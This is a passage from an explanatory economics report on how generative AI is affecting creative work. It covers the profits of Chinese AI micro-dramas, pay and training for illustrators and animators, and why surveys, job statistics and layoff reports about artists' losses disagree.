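DataEye's threshold fits a mid-priced title, but it is far too strict for the cheapest ones and too lenient for the best, even before advertising costs. Even a cheap drama can lose money, however. The creator in the first row had earned less than 20 yuan from theirs by the end of its first month, which suggests only 20,000 to 40,000 views. The China Economic Times reports that more than 90 percent of companies making AI micro-dramas were losing money, so profits seem to be rare.

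There aren't enough viewers for many more titles to succeed. According to 旭日东升6831, the 221,900 titles had 515.7 billion views in total. Even if those views had been divided into exactly 50 million for each successful title, only about 10,300 titles, less than 5 percent, could have reached that threshold.

The audience is growing, but much more slowly than the supply. ByteDance's short-drama app Hongguo had 107 percent more daily users in July 2026 than a year earlier, according to Xinhua. Viewers watch for free and advertisers pay, so lower production costs can't reduce the price to viewers, which is how they would increase demand in the usual model of demand elasticity. Producers keep adding titles mainly because they hope one in ten will be a hit and pay for the rest.

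### Where the savings went

Much of the money that producers saved on crews now goes to platforms, which they pay to promote their dramas. People in the industry told Xinhua that promotion costs far more than production and sometimes takes over 80 percent of revenue. Lin Qiwen, a vice-president of DataEye, told the China Economic Times that production costs had fallen by about 90 percent, but the cost of attracting viewers had more than doubled and the industry's overall returns had fallen by more than half. These are industry estimates, unsupported by published accounts.

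Competition among producers can move the savings from AI to the platform. Suppose a promoted place on an app brings a drama 100,000 yuan in revenue. If the drama costs 80,000 yuan to make, its producer can pay at most 20,000 for the place without losing money. If AI cuts the production cost to 10,000 yuan, the producer can pay up to 90,000, but so can every competitor. They bid the price up to nearly 90,000 yuan, and the platform collects almost all of the savings.

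Platforms also decide how much they pay per view. Peng Kan, a lecturer at Beijing Normal University, told the China Economic Times that Hongguo's free service had changed almost the whole business model of Chinese short dramas. A producer could earn a lot from a small, keen audience when viewers paid to unlock episodes, but with free viewing, producers depend on the platform's recommendations and its rules for sharing advertising money.

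Suppliers of computing power take another part of the savings. Yicai Global reports that computing for one episode now costs 80 to 100 yuan, up from 17, perhaps partly because producers use better models and more retries. Prices for finished dramas have fallen. The Los Angeles producer quoted by 旭日东升6831 estimated that an AI drama for foreign viewers costs 30,000 to 50,000 yuan to make. Some platforms that used to pay about that much now offer 10,000 to 20,000, so a producer has to sell the same drama to several platforms to make a profit.

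Total revenue is still growing, but the number of titles is growing faster. DataEye expects China's market for AI dramas and animation to reach 40 billion yuan in 2026, 138 percent more than in 2025. Based on its counts for Douyin, the number of titles is growing about sevenfold, though the 2026 count covers a wider range of AI dramas. On those figures, average revenue per title would fall by about two-thirds. The number of active production companies dropped from 1,216 to 698 in the first quarter of 2026, according to the China Economic Times.

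The bottlenecks in Chinese short dramas are now attention and good stories. Professionals interviewed for Huxiu's *AI短剧的下一个风口，是孵化原生AI演员？* (2026) called scripts the industry's scarcest resource and advised newcomers to sell scripts to established teams instead of making dramas. Writers may gain from this, but platforms control most of the attention, and publishers own many of the popular stories. Yuewen, a large publisher of web novels, earned more than 430 million yuan from short dramas and AI comic dramas in the first half of 2026. A former animator who writes excellent prompts has neither an audience nor the rights to a popular story, and has to bargain with a studio whose own prices are falling.

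## Skill, entry and training

The makers of China's AI dramas include former animators and people with no art training. How AI affects the value of an animator's years of practice depends largely on which tasks it takes over. Those years no longer earn higher pay if a beginner with a video model can do the job, but they could be worth more than before if someone still has to fix the model's mistakes.

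### Two kinds of clerk

Autor and Thompson (2025) describe two office jobs that computers changed in different ways. Software took over much of the basic bookkeeping that accounting clerks used to do, leaving them the problems that require training. Inventory clerks lost their more skilled tasks, such as computing prices, and kept counting, stocking and weighing.

| American workers | Employment, 1980 | Employment, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
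|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

In Autor and Thompson's model, everyone in an occupation must be able to do all the tasks that machines can't, so the hardest remaining task determines who can enter. When machines take over the easy tasks, the remaining work is more specialised, so fewer people qualify and pay rises. If machines instead take over the hardest task, more people qualify and pay falls. Newcomers then gain because they can move into a better job than they had before, while incumbents lose the extra pay their skill used to earn.

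They tested the model on 303 American occupations between 1980 and 2018. They measured expertise by scoring the words in official task descriptions, counting rare and specialised vocabulary as a sign of expert work, and compared the task lists from 1977 and 2018. When an occupation's expertise rose by a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely occupations differ), its pay rose by about 1.8 percent and its employment fell by about 5 percent, relative to other occupations. The number of tasks mattered separately. Occupations whose task lists grew by 10 percent gained about 3 percent in pay and 14 percent in employment.

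The evidence on pay is stronger than the evidence on jobs. In a further test, Autor and Thompson isolated the changes they could predict from each occupation's routine tasks in 1977. The effect on pay remained, but the effect on employment appeared only when they left out four occupations whose employment had collapsed, including telephone operators. They assume that every job keeps some tasks only people can do, and that demand is elastic enough for cheaper output to create more work. Either assumption could be wrong for illustrators, whose customers can accept a picture made entirely by AI.

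### Opposite predictions for illustrators and animators

Drawing is an illustrator's most expert task. Many people can describe a character and pick the best of four pictures, but few can draw the character themselves. The model therefore predicts that image generators will lower illustrators' pay and let more people into the occupation.

In-betweening is the junior task in hand-drawn animation. Software that does it leaves the key poses to people, so the model predicts higher pay for a smaller group of animators, who would need to draw key poses from their first day. Animators who did only in-betweening are more like the telephone operators, because the software does their whole job.

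In an invented example that combines Autor and Thompson's estimates, illustration and animation each lose a tenth of their tasks. Losing drawing would lower the expertise that illustration requires by 0.2 standard deviations, while losing in-betweening would raise the expertise that animation requires by the same amount.

| | Illustrators lose drawing | Animators lose in-betweening |
|---|---|---|
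| Pay | −7% | No change |
| Employment | −4% | −22% |

Both occupations shrink because losing tasks reduces employment, whether the tasks are hard or easy. Illustration would gain jobs only if the expertise it requires fell by more than 0.28 standard deviations for every tenth of its tasks lost. Real image generators may change the expertise required or the share of tasks lost by much more than these amounts.

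Buyers who generate their own pictures also limit the number of newcomers. Suppose buyers spend $500,000 a year on the work of ten illustrators, who earn $50,000 each. An image generator then lets many more people do the job, and pay falls to the $20,000 those people could earn elsewhere. The same spending now supports 25 illustrators. But if spending falls by more than 60 percent because some buyers generate their own pictures, it supports fewer than ten illustrators, even at the lower pay.

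The stock marketplace that admitted AI images partly fits the prediction. It gained sellers overall, even as weaker artists who didn't use AI left. Its price per image is fixed, so it can't show whether rates would have fallen.

Early data on AI in other occupations support the prediction about pay better than the one about jobs. Bouke Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey analysed hundreds of millions of job adverts from 39 countries. According to King's College London, they found that wages rose where AI took over the less skilled tasks. *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2026) reports that the same study found no such rise where AI took over the expert tasks.

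The *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* from the consultancy PwC (2026) also uses job adverts, and reports that jobs in which AI does the complex work "fall behind". The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) reports that jobs left with the expert tasks are growing twice as fast, with 42 percent higher wage growth. Autor and Thompson would expect the opposite pattern for employment. Adverts are not the same as employment, but the result is consistent with easier entry mattering less than lost demand.

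In Hosseini and Lichtinger's model, the most expert workers face little threat from newcomers, because few people are skilled enough for AI assistance to bring them up to the same level. This should hold for top illustrators if AI only helps weaker artists draw better. But if the generator does the drawing, a newcomer doesn't need to be nearly as skilled, which may be one reason why top freelancers on Upwork lost work too.

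### How junior work trains senior artists

An in-betweener spends all day drawing the frames between a key animator's drawings and fixing the ones that are sent back. After a few thousand drawings, they have learned how a heavy body starts to move and how to keep a face the same shape as it turns. They get this training through work that the studio pays for because it needs the drawings.

Junior designers learn in much the same way. Media Marketing (2026) reports that D&AD, a British organisation that runs design and advertising awards, spoke to 197 creative leaders from 30 countries for a report on AI. D&AD concluded that juniors had learned to tell an adequate solution from a good idea by doing first drafts, mock-ups and corrections, and that AI was taking over this work.

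*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models why employers may automate too much entry-level work. Novices work beside an expert to learn skills that nobody can write down, and they pay for this training by accepting low wages. When a machine does their tasks, their labour loses its value. They can't borrow to pay for the training, because a lender can't repossess a skill. They can accept lower wages, but not below zero, and Disney's unpaid trainees had already reached that limit in the 1930s.

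A studio can gain by cutting a post that the industry needs, as an invented example shows. A junior costs $30,000 a year and makes drawings worth $30,000, so the training is free. An AI tool then makes the same drawings for $10,000, so keeping the junior costs the studio an extra $20,000. Suppose a year of training makes the junior worth $50,000 more, after wages, to whichever studios employ them later. The industry would gain $30,000 by keeping the post. But if the junior has only a one-in-four chance of staying, the studio can expect to get back only $12,500, so it cuts the post. Other studios do the same, and some years later they all compete for too few key animators.

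The junior could save the post by accepting $7,500 less, which is easier for someone whose parents pay the rent.

Ide also shows that training can deteriorate even if the number of junior jobs does not fall. If the best studios automate first, beginners learn from weaker artists and later pass on what they learned. The effect reverses if AI saves experts enough supervision time for each to take on more juniors. No one seems to have tracked which of these is happening in animation.

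The industry can probably replace part of the old training. Los Angeles lost most of its television in-betweening in the 1980s and still found artists for the booms that followed, many of them from art colleges. But college students pay for their training, whereas in-betweeners earned a wage while they learned.

### Are studios hiring fewer beginners?

The Animation Guild predicted in September 2024 that entry-level jobs would be the most at risk from AI. Kidscreen's *The Animation Guild sounds the alarm on AI’s potential* (2024) reports that the union expected the greatest harm to people from less affluent backgrounds and underrepresented communities, who use these jobs to start a career. The union was negotiating its contract at the time and had a reason to stress the danger. Its prediction was also a forecast, not a count of jobs already cut.

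More Animation Guild members wanted job protection than training. In a March 2024 survey described in Animation Magazine's *Animation Guild Report Raises Alarms about AI’s Industry Impact*, 75 percent of respondents wanted minimum staffing or guaranteed weeks of work, and 46 percent wanted paid training for new roles that use AI.

Two years later, there still seem to be no public hiring figures for artists and animators by age or experience. The closest data come from advertising agencies, which employ designers and illustrators among many other staff. In the annual census by IPA (2026), the trade body for British agencies, total staff fell by 6.8 percent in the year to September 2025. Creative and other non-media agencies lost 14.3 percent of their staff, while agencies that plan and buy advertising space grew slightly.

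Young people suffered a disproportionate share of the losses. The number of employees aged 25 or under fell from 3,632 to 2,936, or 19.2 percent, according to IPA figures in Brandcom's *UK Ad Agencies Undergo Their Biggest Exodus Of Staff*. That leaves a fall of only about 5 percent among older staff. The Media Leader reports that the share of agencies with trainees or apprentices dropped from 56 to 43.4 percent, and that vacancies at creative agencies fell by 47.2 percent.

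These figures fit the forecast, but they don't show how much of the fall is due to AI. The IPA also found that 24 percent of agencies expected to cut jobs directly because of AI in 2026, three times as many as had done so in 2025. So only about 8 percent made such cuts in 2025, when the number of young staff fell by 19 percent. AI could still have discouraged hiring at the others. When an agency stops recruiting, its youngest age group shrinks even if nobody is dismissed, because people turn 26 and aren't replaced.

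The pattern is similar in the United States. SmartBrief's *Redefining junior level agency positions in the Age of AI* reports that people aged 20 to 24 now make up a little over 6 percent of agency workers, down from just over 10 percent a few years ago. It attributes part of the decline to mergers and pressure on profits, and notes that some agencies are hiring more juniors.

Employers disagree about the cause. In Creative Bloq's *Are junior creative roles really disappearing?* (2026), Tyler Berry of the design agency YeahNice blames the economy more than AI. Jeff Bowerman says his agency, Dept, has been reluctant to hire juniors "because of the time and energy to train them", which is close to the problem in Ide's model. The article also cites a count in which 13 of 100 creative job listings were entry-level, but without an earlier count this can't show a decline.

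Research on other occupations suggests that junior posts will survive best where the work requires judgement. Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms, who expected AI to reduce their hiring of experienced workers, and of beginners even more. In an experiment, the managers were 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of a beginner when the tasks needed judgement and knowledge of the context. In-betweening is closer to the standardised tasks that managers were more willing to give to AI.

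Adobe (2026), which sells AI image tools, reports that demand for creative roles rose in the evidence it examined, while work shifted from making first drafts towards selecting and directing. If so, studios and agencies could hire more artists but offer fewer jobs in which beginners can learn.

Some animation studios are still hiring beginners. *Junior 2D Animator*, an advert from the Bristol studio Productions, offers £540 to £600 a week for work on a preschool series from January 2027. The studio asks for experience with professional animation software and a good understanding of timing, so applicants must have learned the basics elsewhere. Illustration Jobs' *Graduate Placement* (2026) advertises six months of paid training at Princess Bento, a Melbourne studio, with support from Victoria's state screen agency, VicScreen. Public money can pay for training that also benefits other studios,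 but one placement can't show that Princess Bento would have hired nobody without that support.

### Who uses AI and who refuses

Many professional artists refuse to use AI even when it affects their business. For *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026) surveyed 378 visual artists between October 2025 and January 2026. Eighty-five percent never used generative AI in their work, and 99 percent disliked it. Fifty-four percent said it had reduced their income, and 61 percent reported disruption to their employment or business. A third said clients or employers now expected work sooner.

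The sample probably overstates both the refusal and the harm. Jiang and a few trusted artists recruited some participants directly and found most of the rest through Jiang's social network and online communities. The invitation described a study of AI's effects on the workplace, which would attract people with strong complaints. The researchers acknowledge this bias. They checked that online participants were professionals, for instance by asking for a portfolio. The answers are therefore good evidence of what many working artists experience, but not of what share of artists experience it.

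By contrast, nearly all the design and media freelancers Hasan interviewed in Bangladesh used AI, but the sample was mostly students, and few people in it can have had established clients to lose.

Employers and clients also influence whether an artist uses AI. In Jiang and colleagues' survey, the artists whose clients discouraged AI were mostly freelancers or people who dealt with customers directly, while those under pressure to use it tended to have formal jobs. One illustrator said publishers enforced bans on AI more strictly than advertisers did. An artist in media and marketing recalled a boss saying that employees who wanted a future at the company had to "embrace" AI.

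*A Workers' Inquiry* (Ahmed, 2025), an unreviewed undergraduate report, says that animation workers in British Columbia objected to the way employers introduced the tools, describing the process as opaque and imposed from above. Animation Magazine reports that opposition is especially strong among concept artists, who have already lost work to image generators.

Advertising agencies want juniors who can use AI, but in Digiday's *‘There’s no room for purists’* an interviewer called relying on it too much a "red flag", because some applicants had no point of view of their own.

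### When refusing AI makes financial sense

Artists who refuse AI can protect their reputation with clients who want human work. One illustrator told Jiang and colleagues that art directors would "blacklist immediately" anyone they caught using AI. Another said that the spread of AI images had brought in more customers. But artists who refuse AI may leave the growing part of the market to newcomers, as happened on the stock marketplace.

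A simple calculation shows why both arguments can be right for different people. Let h be the share of an artist's income that comes from clients who would leave if the artist used AI, and g the increase in income from everyone else. Using AI pays only if

(1 − h) × (1 + g) > 1, or g > h / (1 − h)

An artist who gets half their income from such clients would have to double their income from the others to make up the loss. If the share is 10 percent, an 11 percent increase is enough. A newcomer has no clients to lose, so any increase is a gain.

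People who argue that refusers miss out also tend to exaggerate what refusers could earn by switching. In the earlier example, newcomers earned $20,000 doing work that used to pay $50,000. An established illustrator who adopts the same tool competes with them and, because using AI doesn't make drawing scarce again, earns about the same unless clients also value something else the illustrator offers. Refusal therefore looks sensible for artists with loyal private clients or publishers who ban AI. It is a poor strategy for someone who sells anonymous images to businesses, but adopting AI may not restore that person's income either.

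Jiang and colleagues' survey can't show how much income artists lose by refusing to use AI. Fewer than 60 participants used it, many of them under pressure, and the published results don't compare their incomes with those of artists who refused. Artists who use AI in secret also had a good reason not to take part.

### From making pictures to checking them

Artists can also lose skill by using AI if correcting its output replaces their own practice. In *From Producing to Validating*, Rajpal (2026) argues that this is happening to freelancers. In an unfinished interview study, freelancers described clients who generate routine work themselves, notice that something is wrong with it and hire a person to correct it for less than they used to pay for original work. The freelancer loses both income and paid hours of practice.

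Translators went through this earlier. As machine translation improved, agencies increasingly hired them to edit its output at lower rates. Fixing a fluent but wrong sentence can take more care than translating it from scratch, so some translators did harder work for less money. Better machine translation then reduced the need for editing too. Rajpal expects the same to happen to other freelancers, who would lose their old skill without gaining a new one.

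This position paper is based on translation and programming, and it doesn't measure anyone's skill before and after. Its argument applies to some art jobs more than others. A 3D artist in Jiang and colleagues' survey received AI images from clients as starting points. Someone who models a character from such an image still gets plenty of practice, while someone who spends the day removing extra fingers from finished pictures gets very little practice in composition or anatomy.

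If checking AI output requires skill, its price should rise as skilled people become scarce, but Rajpal reports that clients treat it as work almost anyone can do. They may be right about a social media post, where a small mistake doesn't matter. In animation, a director will notice if a character's walk looks weightless, and somebody has to know why. An experienced animator can rely on years of drawing to find the fault, but a junior whose first job is checking AI frames hasn't had that practice and may not be able to redraw the walk.

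## Why surveys, job statistics and layoff reports disagree

In October 2025, about 12 percent of nearly 25,000 Japanese creative workers said generative AI had reduced their income. In a British survey published a year later, 46 percent of illustrators said they had lost work to generative AI. But an economist who examined American data up to 2024 found no general fall in artists' earnings. These findings come from different people, questions and years, and most of them can be true at once.

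### What the surveys asked

The Freelance League of Japan ran the largest survey. Amber V reports in *89% of Japanese artists consider generative AI “a serious threat”* that 54.2 percent of the 24,991 respondents were illustrators, 15 percent manga artists and 2.2 percent animators. According to The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI*, 9.3 percent of respondents had lost between 10 and 50 percent of their income to AI over the past year, and another 2.7 percent had lost more than half.

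If everyone earned the same beforehand and nobody else's income changed, these figures imply that the group's average income fell by between 2 and 7 percent. Many more respondents called AI a threat to their livelihood (88.6 percent) than had lost income.

The newspaper Nikkei and Japan's Freelance Association asked about 300 visual creators almost the same question in March and April 2026. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Impact* reports that 22 percent had lost income because of AI, 9 percent had gained and 49 percent had seen no change. About 4 percent had lost at least half of their sales.

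The gap between 12 and 22 percent arises partly because more than a quarter of the Freelance League's respondents didn't draw for a living. If none of them lost income, the share among the rest would be 17 percent (12/0.713). The League's figure also seems to leave out losses of less than 10 percent, and Nikkei asked five months later. With only 300 respondents, chance could account for a few more points.

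The Association of Illustrators, a British trade body, asked a broader question. The Beijing News' *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026) reports that 46 percent of 549 respondents had lost work because a client chose AI, up from 32 percent in 2025. An illustrator who loses one £300 commission and finds another the next week counts towards the 46 percent despite losing no income. Anyone who has lost work once also counts in every later survey, so the figure can't fall over time for the same group of people.

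More than half of the British respondents said their illustration income had fallen over the past 12 months, and 22 percent said it had fallen by more than half. That question covered losses from any cause, and the association warned against blaming AI for everything, because the economy was weak and clients had been cutting creative budgets for years. Among those who had lost work to AI and could estimate the amount, just over half put the year's loss at £2,500 or more, and almost a quarter at £10,000 or more.

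The *State of Illustration* report, from the directory Hire an Illustrator, tracks earnings instead of asking about AI. Its survey of 1,500 illustrators worldwide found rising median earnings for full-time illustrators in the United States and Britain but falling earnings for part-timers, according to The Daily Cartoonist's *State of Illustration 2025*.

Median full-time earnings can rise when low earners switch to part-time work, even if nobody earns more. Imagine five full-time illustrators who earn £20,000, £30,000, £40,000, £50,000 and £60,000, so the median is £40,000. If the two lowest earners take other jobs and illustrate only part-time, the full-time median rises to £50,000. This may be part of what happened, because the report also found more illustrators supplementing their income with other jobs.

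| Survey | Respondents | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance League of Japan, October 2025 | 24,991 creative workers, 71% of whom draw | Did AI reduce your income in the past year? | About 12% yes |
| Nikkei, March–April 2026 | About 300 visual creators | Did AI reduce your income in the past year? | 22% yes |
| Association of Illustrators, 2026 | 549 illustrators | Have you lost work because a client used AI? | 46% yes |
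| State of Illustration 2025 | 1,500 illustrators | What do you earn? | Up for full-timers in the US and UK, down for part-timers |

### Who answers a survey about AI

People who have lost work to AI have more reason to answer a survey about it, a problem researchers call self-selection. In its invitation to the British survey, *AI and the Future of Illustration*, the Association of Illustrators mentions reduced fees and shorter deadlines before the first question. It says it will use the answers for campaigning and asks readers to pass the link on. The association also invites people to respond "whether AI has affected your practice directly, indirectly, or not at all", but those with nothing to report are less likely to do so.

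Even a moderate difference in response rates can change a survey's result a lot. If 200 out of 1,000 illustrators have lost some work to AI, the true share is 20 percent. But if 30 percent of those 200 answer the survey and only 10 percent of the other 800 do, 60 answers come from people who lost work and 80 from people who didn't. The survey result is then 43 percent, more than double the true share.

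In general, if p is the true share and people who lost work are r times as likely to respond, the survey reports

p × r / (p × r + 1 − p)

If affected people were twice as likely as others to answer the British survey, the reported 46 percent corresponds to a true share of about 30 percent. If they were three times as likely, the true share was about 22 percent. The actual ratio is unknown because the survey used an open link, which leaves no record of who saw the invitation and ignored it.

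A large sample doesn't correct for self-selection. With 24,991 respondents, chance would move the Japanese figure by less than half a percentage point, but the figure could still be far too high or too low if the respondents weren't representative. Self-selection may have biased the Japanese survey less, though, because it attracted many people who were worried about AI but hadn't lost money.

The mix of respondents can also change from one year to the next. In the 2026 British survey, 60 percent of people who considered themselves part of a marginalised group had lost work to AI, compared with 36 percent of the others. The overall figure was 46 percent, which implies that about 42 percent of respondents were in the marginalised group. If that share had been half as large and each group had answered the same way, the overall figure would have been 41 percent. Part of the rise from 32 to 46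 percent could therefore reflect who received the survey link.

Some errors make losses look too small. Illustrators who have left the profession rarely answer its surveys. A client who generates a picture instead of commissioning one usually doesn't tell the artist who would have got the job, so artists can only guess why they get fewer enquiries.

The survey of 378 visual artists discussed earlier has the same weakness. QM Centre for Creative Collaboration's *Key Findings*, from a survey of British creative workers, reports that AI disproportionately affected freelancers and the self-employed, and that respondents expected worse effects than they had experienced so far. Surveys that mix expected and actual losses will therefore make AI look more harmful than it has been.

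### How a few estimates became £105 million

Trade bodies sometimes multiply the average loss in a survey by their whole membership. The Association of Photographers, which has about 3,000 members, mostly in Britain, did this in 2025. 1854 Photography's *It is time for image-makers to get organised to protect themselves* gives an average loss of £14,400 and a total of £43.2 million, exactly 3,000 times as much. The average in the January 2026 survey was £34,900, and PhotoWorkout's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to AI* puts the total at £104.7 million.

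That total assumes every member lost £34,900, including the 80 percent who didn't respond. But only 58 percent of respondents had lost any work to AI.

The average loss of £34,900 is probably based on amounts given by only about 29 photographers. PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* gives the total loss as "£1,012 million ($1.4M)", which must be a misprint for £1.012 million, given the dollar amount. Dividing the corrected total by the average gives 29.

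| Who lost £34,900 | Number of people | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| The photographers who seem to have given an amount | 29 | £1.0 million |
| All respondents who lost work | 348 | £12.1 million |
| The same share of all members | 1,740 | £60.7 million |
| All members | 3,000 | £104.7 million |

The true figure is probably well below the one in the last row. Photographers with large losses are more likely to have calculated them, and several people can count the same lost job. If three photographers quote £5,000 for a campaign and the client generates the pictures instead, all three may report a £5,000 loss, although only one would have been hired.

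The survey also found that respondents' income had risen by 10 percent over the year. Both results can be right, because photographers may have replaced the lost commissions with other work. But *Brave New World?* (2026), on the Association of Photographers' website, describes income as "down by 142%". Income can't fall by more than 100 percent, so this description is wrong. The figure is the increase in the average reported loss, from £14,400 to £34,900.

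### Makridis and the exposure index

Official statistics avoid most of the self-selection problem because government agencies choose whom to ask. *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (Makridis, 2025), published in the Journal of Cultural Economics in 2026, used two American sources for 2017 to 2024. One is a survey of employers about the jobs and wages on their payrolls. The other is the American Community Survey, which asks households about their work and includes the self-employed.

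Makridis used difference-in-differences to compare artistic occupations that are highly exposed to AI with less exposed ones, before and after the release of ChatGPT. Earnings in the exposed group did about as well as those in the less exposed group, or slightly better. In some versions of the analysis, employment in the exposed occupations grew more slowly in 2023. Hours worked rose more clearly than pay did. In *Post-ChatGPT* (2026), an article by the W. P. Carey School of Business, Makridis notes that the earnings estimates had high standard errors and that the data cover only the early days of generative AI.

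The exposure scores come from an index published in 2024, which counts only tasks that a large language model could do or help with. Makridis, in *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, lists some of the scores:

| Occupation | Exposure to language models |
|---|---|
| Music directors and composers | 0.70 |
| Special effects artists and animators | 0.54 |
| Art directors, producers and directors | About 0.50 |
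| Craft artists and choreographers | 0.27–0.28 |
| Actors | 0.18 |
| Dancers | 0.04 |

This ranking is a poor measure of the effect of image generators. Composers have the highest score, although image generators such as Midjourney can't write music. Animators also score highly, but a language model mostly helps them with the planning and paperwork around their drawings.

An AI exposure index that poorly matches the jobs image generators affect makes real losses look smaller. Suppose image generators cut animators' pay by 10 percent and craft artists' by 4 percent, but don't affect composers or dancers. If the index classes animators and composers as exposed, in equal numbers, that group's pay falls by an average of 5 percent. If the comparison group is half craft artists and half dancers, its pay falls by 2 percent. The difference between the groups is only 3 percentage points, although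 animators lost 10 percent of their pay.

The pandemic also complicates the comparison. Dancers and actors lost much of their work when theatres closed, then regained it. Their recovery could explain why the more exposed occupations, which had less to recover, grew more slowly in 2023. Hours also began to rise in 2022, but ChatGPT came out too late in the year to have caused most of that year's increase.

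The employer survey is also slow to show change. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics combines six half-yearly surveys for each estimate, so half of the data behind the May 2024 figures dates from before ChatGPT's release. If employment in an occupation had fallen by 20 percent immediately after the release, those figures would have shown a fall of only about 10 percent.

In a summary of the study for the Association for Cultural Economics International, Makridis warns against reading the results as reassurance and suggests that damage may appear in hiring and contracts before it appears in wages. The study is good evidence against a sudden collapse in artists' average pay by 2023. It is much weaker evidence about illustrators, and it can't cover the video models that matter most to animators.

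### What payroll counts miss

Employers report only the people on their payrolls, so their figures leave out most freelance illustrators and animators. If a publisher stops commissioning ten freelance illustrators and keeps its one art director, its payroll doesn't change, whereas cutting ten staff illustrators would show up as ten lost jobs.

Household surveys include freelancers but usually classify people by their main job. An illustrator who loses half of their commissions and takes a full-time job in a shop becomes a shop worker in the statistics. Average earnings among the remaining illustrators may even rise, as in the example of the five full-time illustrators.

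American job statistics also group illustrators with painters and sculptors, and animators with special effects artists. More work for gallery painters could therefore hide a fall in book illustration.

The broader American creative industries lost more than 200,000 jobs in four years, according to an analysis by the data journalist Joseph Politano, reported in *Creative Industries Have Been Eviscerated by AI, Data Shows* (Wilkins, 2026). The steepest losses were in digital arts such as graphic design, and in broadcasting, publishing, film and sound recording. Employment in museums and the performing arts grew.

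AI could explain the split between screens and live arts, but so could audiences returning to theatres while television lost advertising. Industry counts also include everyone a company employs, so when a newspaper lays off sales staff, those layoffs count as lost "creative" jobs.

The timing suggests that AI isn't the only cause. Almost 50,000 of the losses came in the last year, about the same as the yearly average for the previous three years. Over that time, image generators went from drawing malformed hands to producing finished advertisements. If AI had caused most of the losses, they would probably have accelerated, unless some other cause was fading at the same time.

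In Japan, animation workers' pay has changed little. The Japan Animation Creators Association surveys them every few years, most recently as part of two government projects. Its report, JAniCA's *アニメーション制作者実態調査2026* (2026), makes it possible to compare late 2025 with late 2022:

| | Late 2022 | Late 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean annual income | 4.555 million yen | 4.446 million yen | −2% |
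| Median annual income | 4.225 million yen | 4.0 million yen | −5% |
| Hours worked per month | 198.3 | 190.6 | −4% |
| Years of experience | 15.7 | 14.3 | −9% |
| Responses | 429 | 983 | |

Mean income per hour rose by almost 2 percent, though Japanese prices rose faster. The later respondents also had less experience, which could explain the small fall in annual income without any change in rates. The association couldn't calculate a response rate for either year. Still, these numbers are hard to reconcile with a collapse in animators' pay by late 2025.

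### More job adverts, from a different source

Job adverts could show a change in demand before payrolls do. Adobe's *The Future of Creative Work, Vol 1* (2026) reports that American adverts for creative professionals rose by 8 percent between September 2025 and April 2026, from about 10,500 to 11,300. Adobe sells AI tools and benefits if its customers believe that AI and creative jobs can grow together.

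Adobe took the September adverts from Indeed, Behance and Dribbble, but a change in Indeed's policy forced it to get the April adverts from the data company Revelio Labs. An 8 percent difference could easily come from the way these sources collect and classify adverts. Hiring also varies with the season, and Adobe compared an autumn month with a spring one.

The figures are more informative about the skills employers ask for. The share of adverts that required AI skills rose from 10 to 15 percent, and their number rose from about 1,050 to 1,700. The number that didn't require them barely grew, from about 9,450 to 9,600. Adverts that required AI skills therefore accounted for about four-fifths of the increase. The change of source alone is less likely to explain such a large shift, though it could if Revelio Labs covers more big companies, which ask for AI skills more often.

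In Adobe's interviews, several people also said they were making fewer social media images because clients now generated their own. Job adverts would not show this lost work, since clients rarely advertise for a single Instagram picture.

### The forecast for 2026

In late 2023 the consultancy CVL Economics surveyed 300 executives and managers for The Animation Guild, the Concept Art Association and two other groups. Animation Magazine's *Animation Guild Co-Commissioned Study on AI Jobs Impact “Demands Urgent Attention”* reports the widely quoted forecast that by 2026, a date now reached, AI would affect about 118,500 American film, television and animation jobs, or 21.4 percent of the total.

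The study predicted that AI would affect enough of the tasks in these jobs for employers to consolidate, replace or eliminate them, but news reports often treated this as a forecast of lost jobs. If a studio merges the jobs of a layout artist and a background painter, both jobs count as affected, whether one person leaves or both stay and share the new work.

As a forecast of eliminated jobs, 21.4 percent was almost certainly too high. At the rate Politano found, all American creative industries together lost about 150,000 jobs in the three years after the survey. For AI to have eliminated 118,500 jobs in film, television and animation, those industries would need to account for almost four-fifths of the net losses, with AI as the only cause. That would leave little for graphic design and publishing, which also had some of the steepest falls. (Net figures can hide eliminated jobs if studios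 created others, but few people in Hollywood describe a hiring boom.)

It may have been too low as a forecast of affected tasks. In the Association of Illustrators' survey, 62 percent of respondents had received AI images in a client's brief or mood board, and clients had asked 36 percent to copy, alter or redraw an AI image. The respondents weren't film workers, but their answers show how common it is for AI to change a job without eliminating it. Corrêa de Brito (2026) reports in *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho* that comic artists had both lost jobs to AI and been hired to refine its pictures.

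Three-quarters of the same executives said in 2023, before studios had usable video models, that AI had already helped to eliminate, reduce or consolidate jobs in their division. One merged job in a division of 500 people would be enough for a yes, so the answer doesn't show how many jobs were involved.

### Why Disney and Pixar cut jobs in 2026

Disney made three rounds of layoffs in the first seven months of 2026. *Pixar Hit By Disney Layoffs Amid 'Long And Lean' Production Shift* (Lang, 2026) reports that the company merged its marketing departments in January, cut about 1,000 jobs in April and began cutting hundreds more in July. The July cuts included staff at the sports channel ESPN, in television and in corporate roles, but Pixar reportedly had the largest reductions of any Disney film studio.

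Even if AI had caused every job loss in April and July, the two rounds of layoffs would amount to less than 2 percent of the 118,500 jobs in the forecast. Many of the losses clearly had other causes. A company that combines several marketing departments needs fewer marketing managers whether or not it uses AI.

Mergers create the same kind of duplication, and often debt too. Suppose a studio borrows $50 billion at 6 percent interest to buy a competitor. It now owes $3 billion a year in interest, which is the cost of 20,000 employees at $150,000 each. It will look for savings even if no tool has made anyone more productive. Its executives may still prefer to mention AI, because investors would rather hear about new technology than interest payments.

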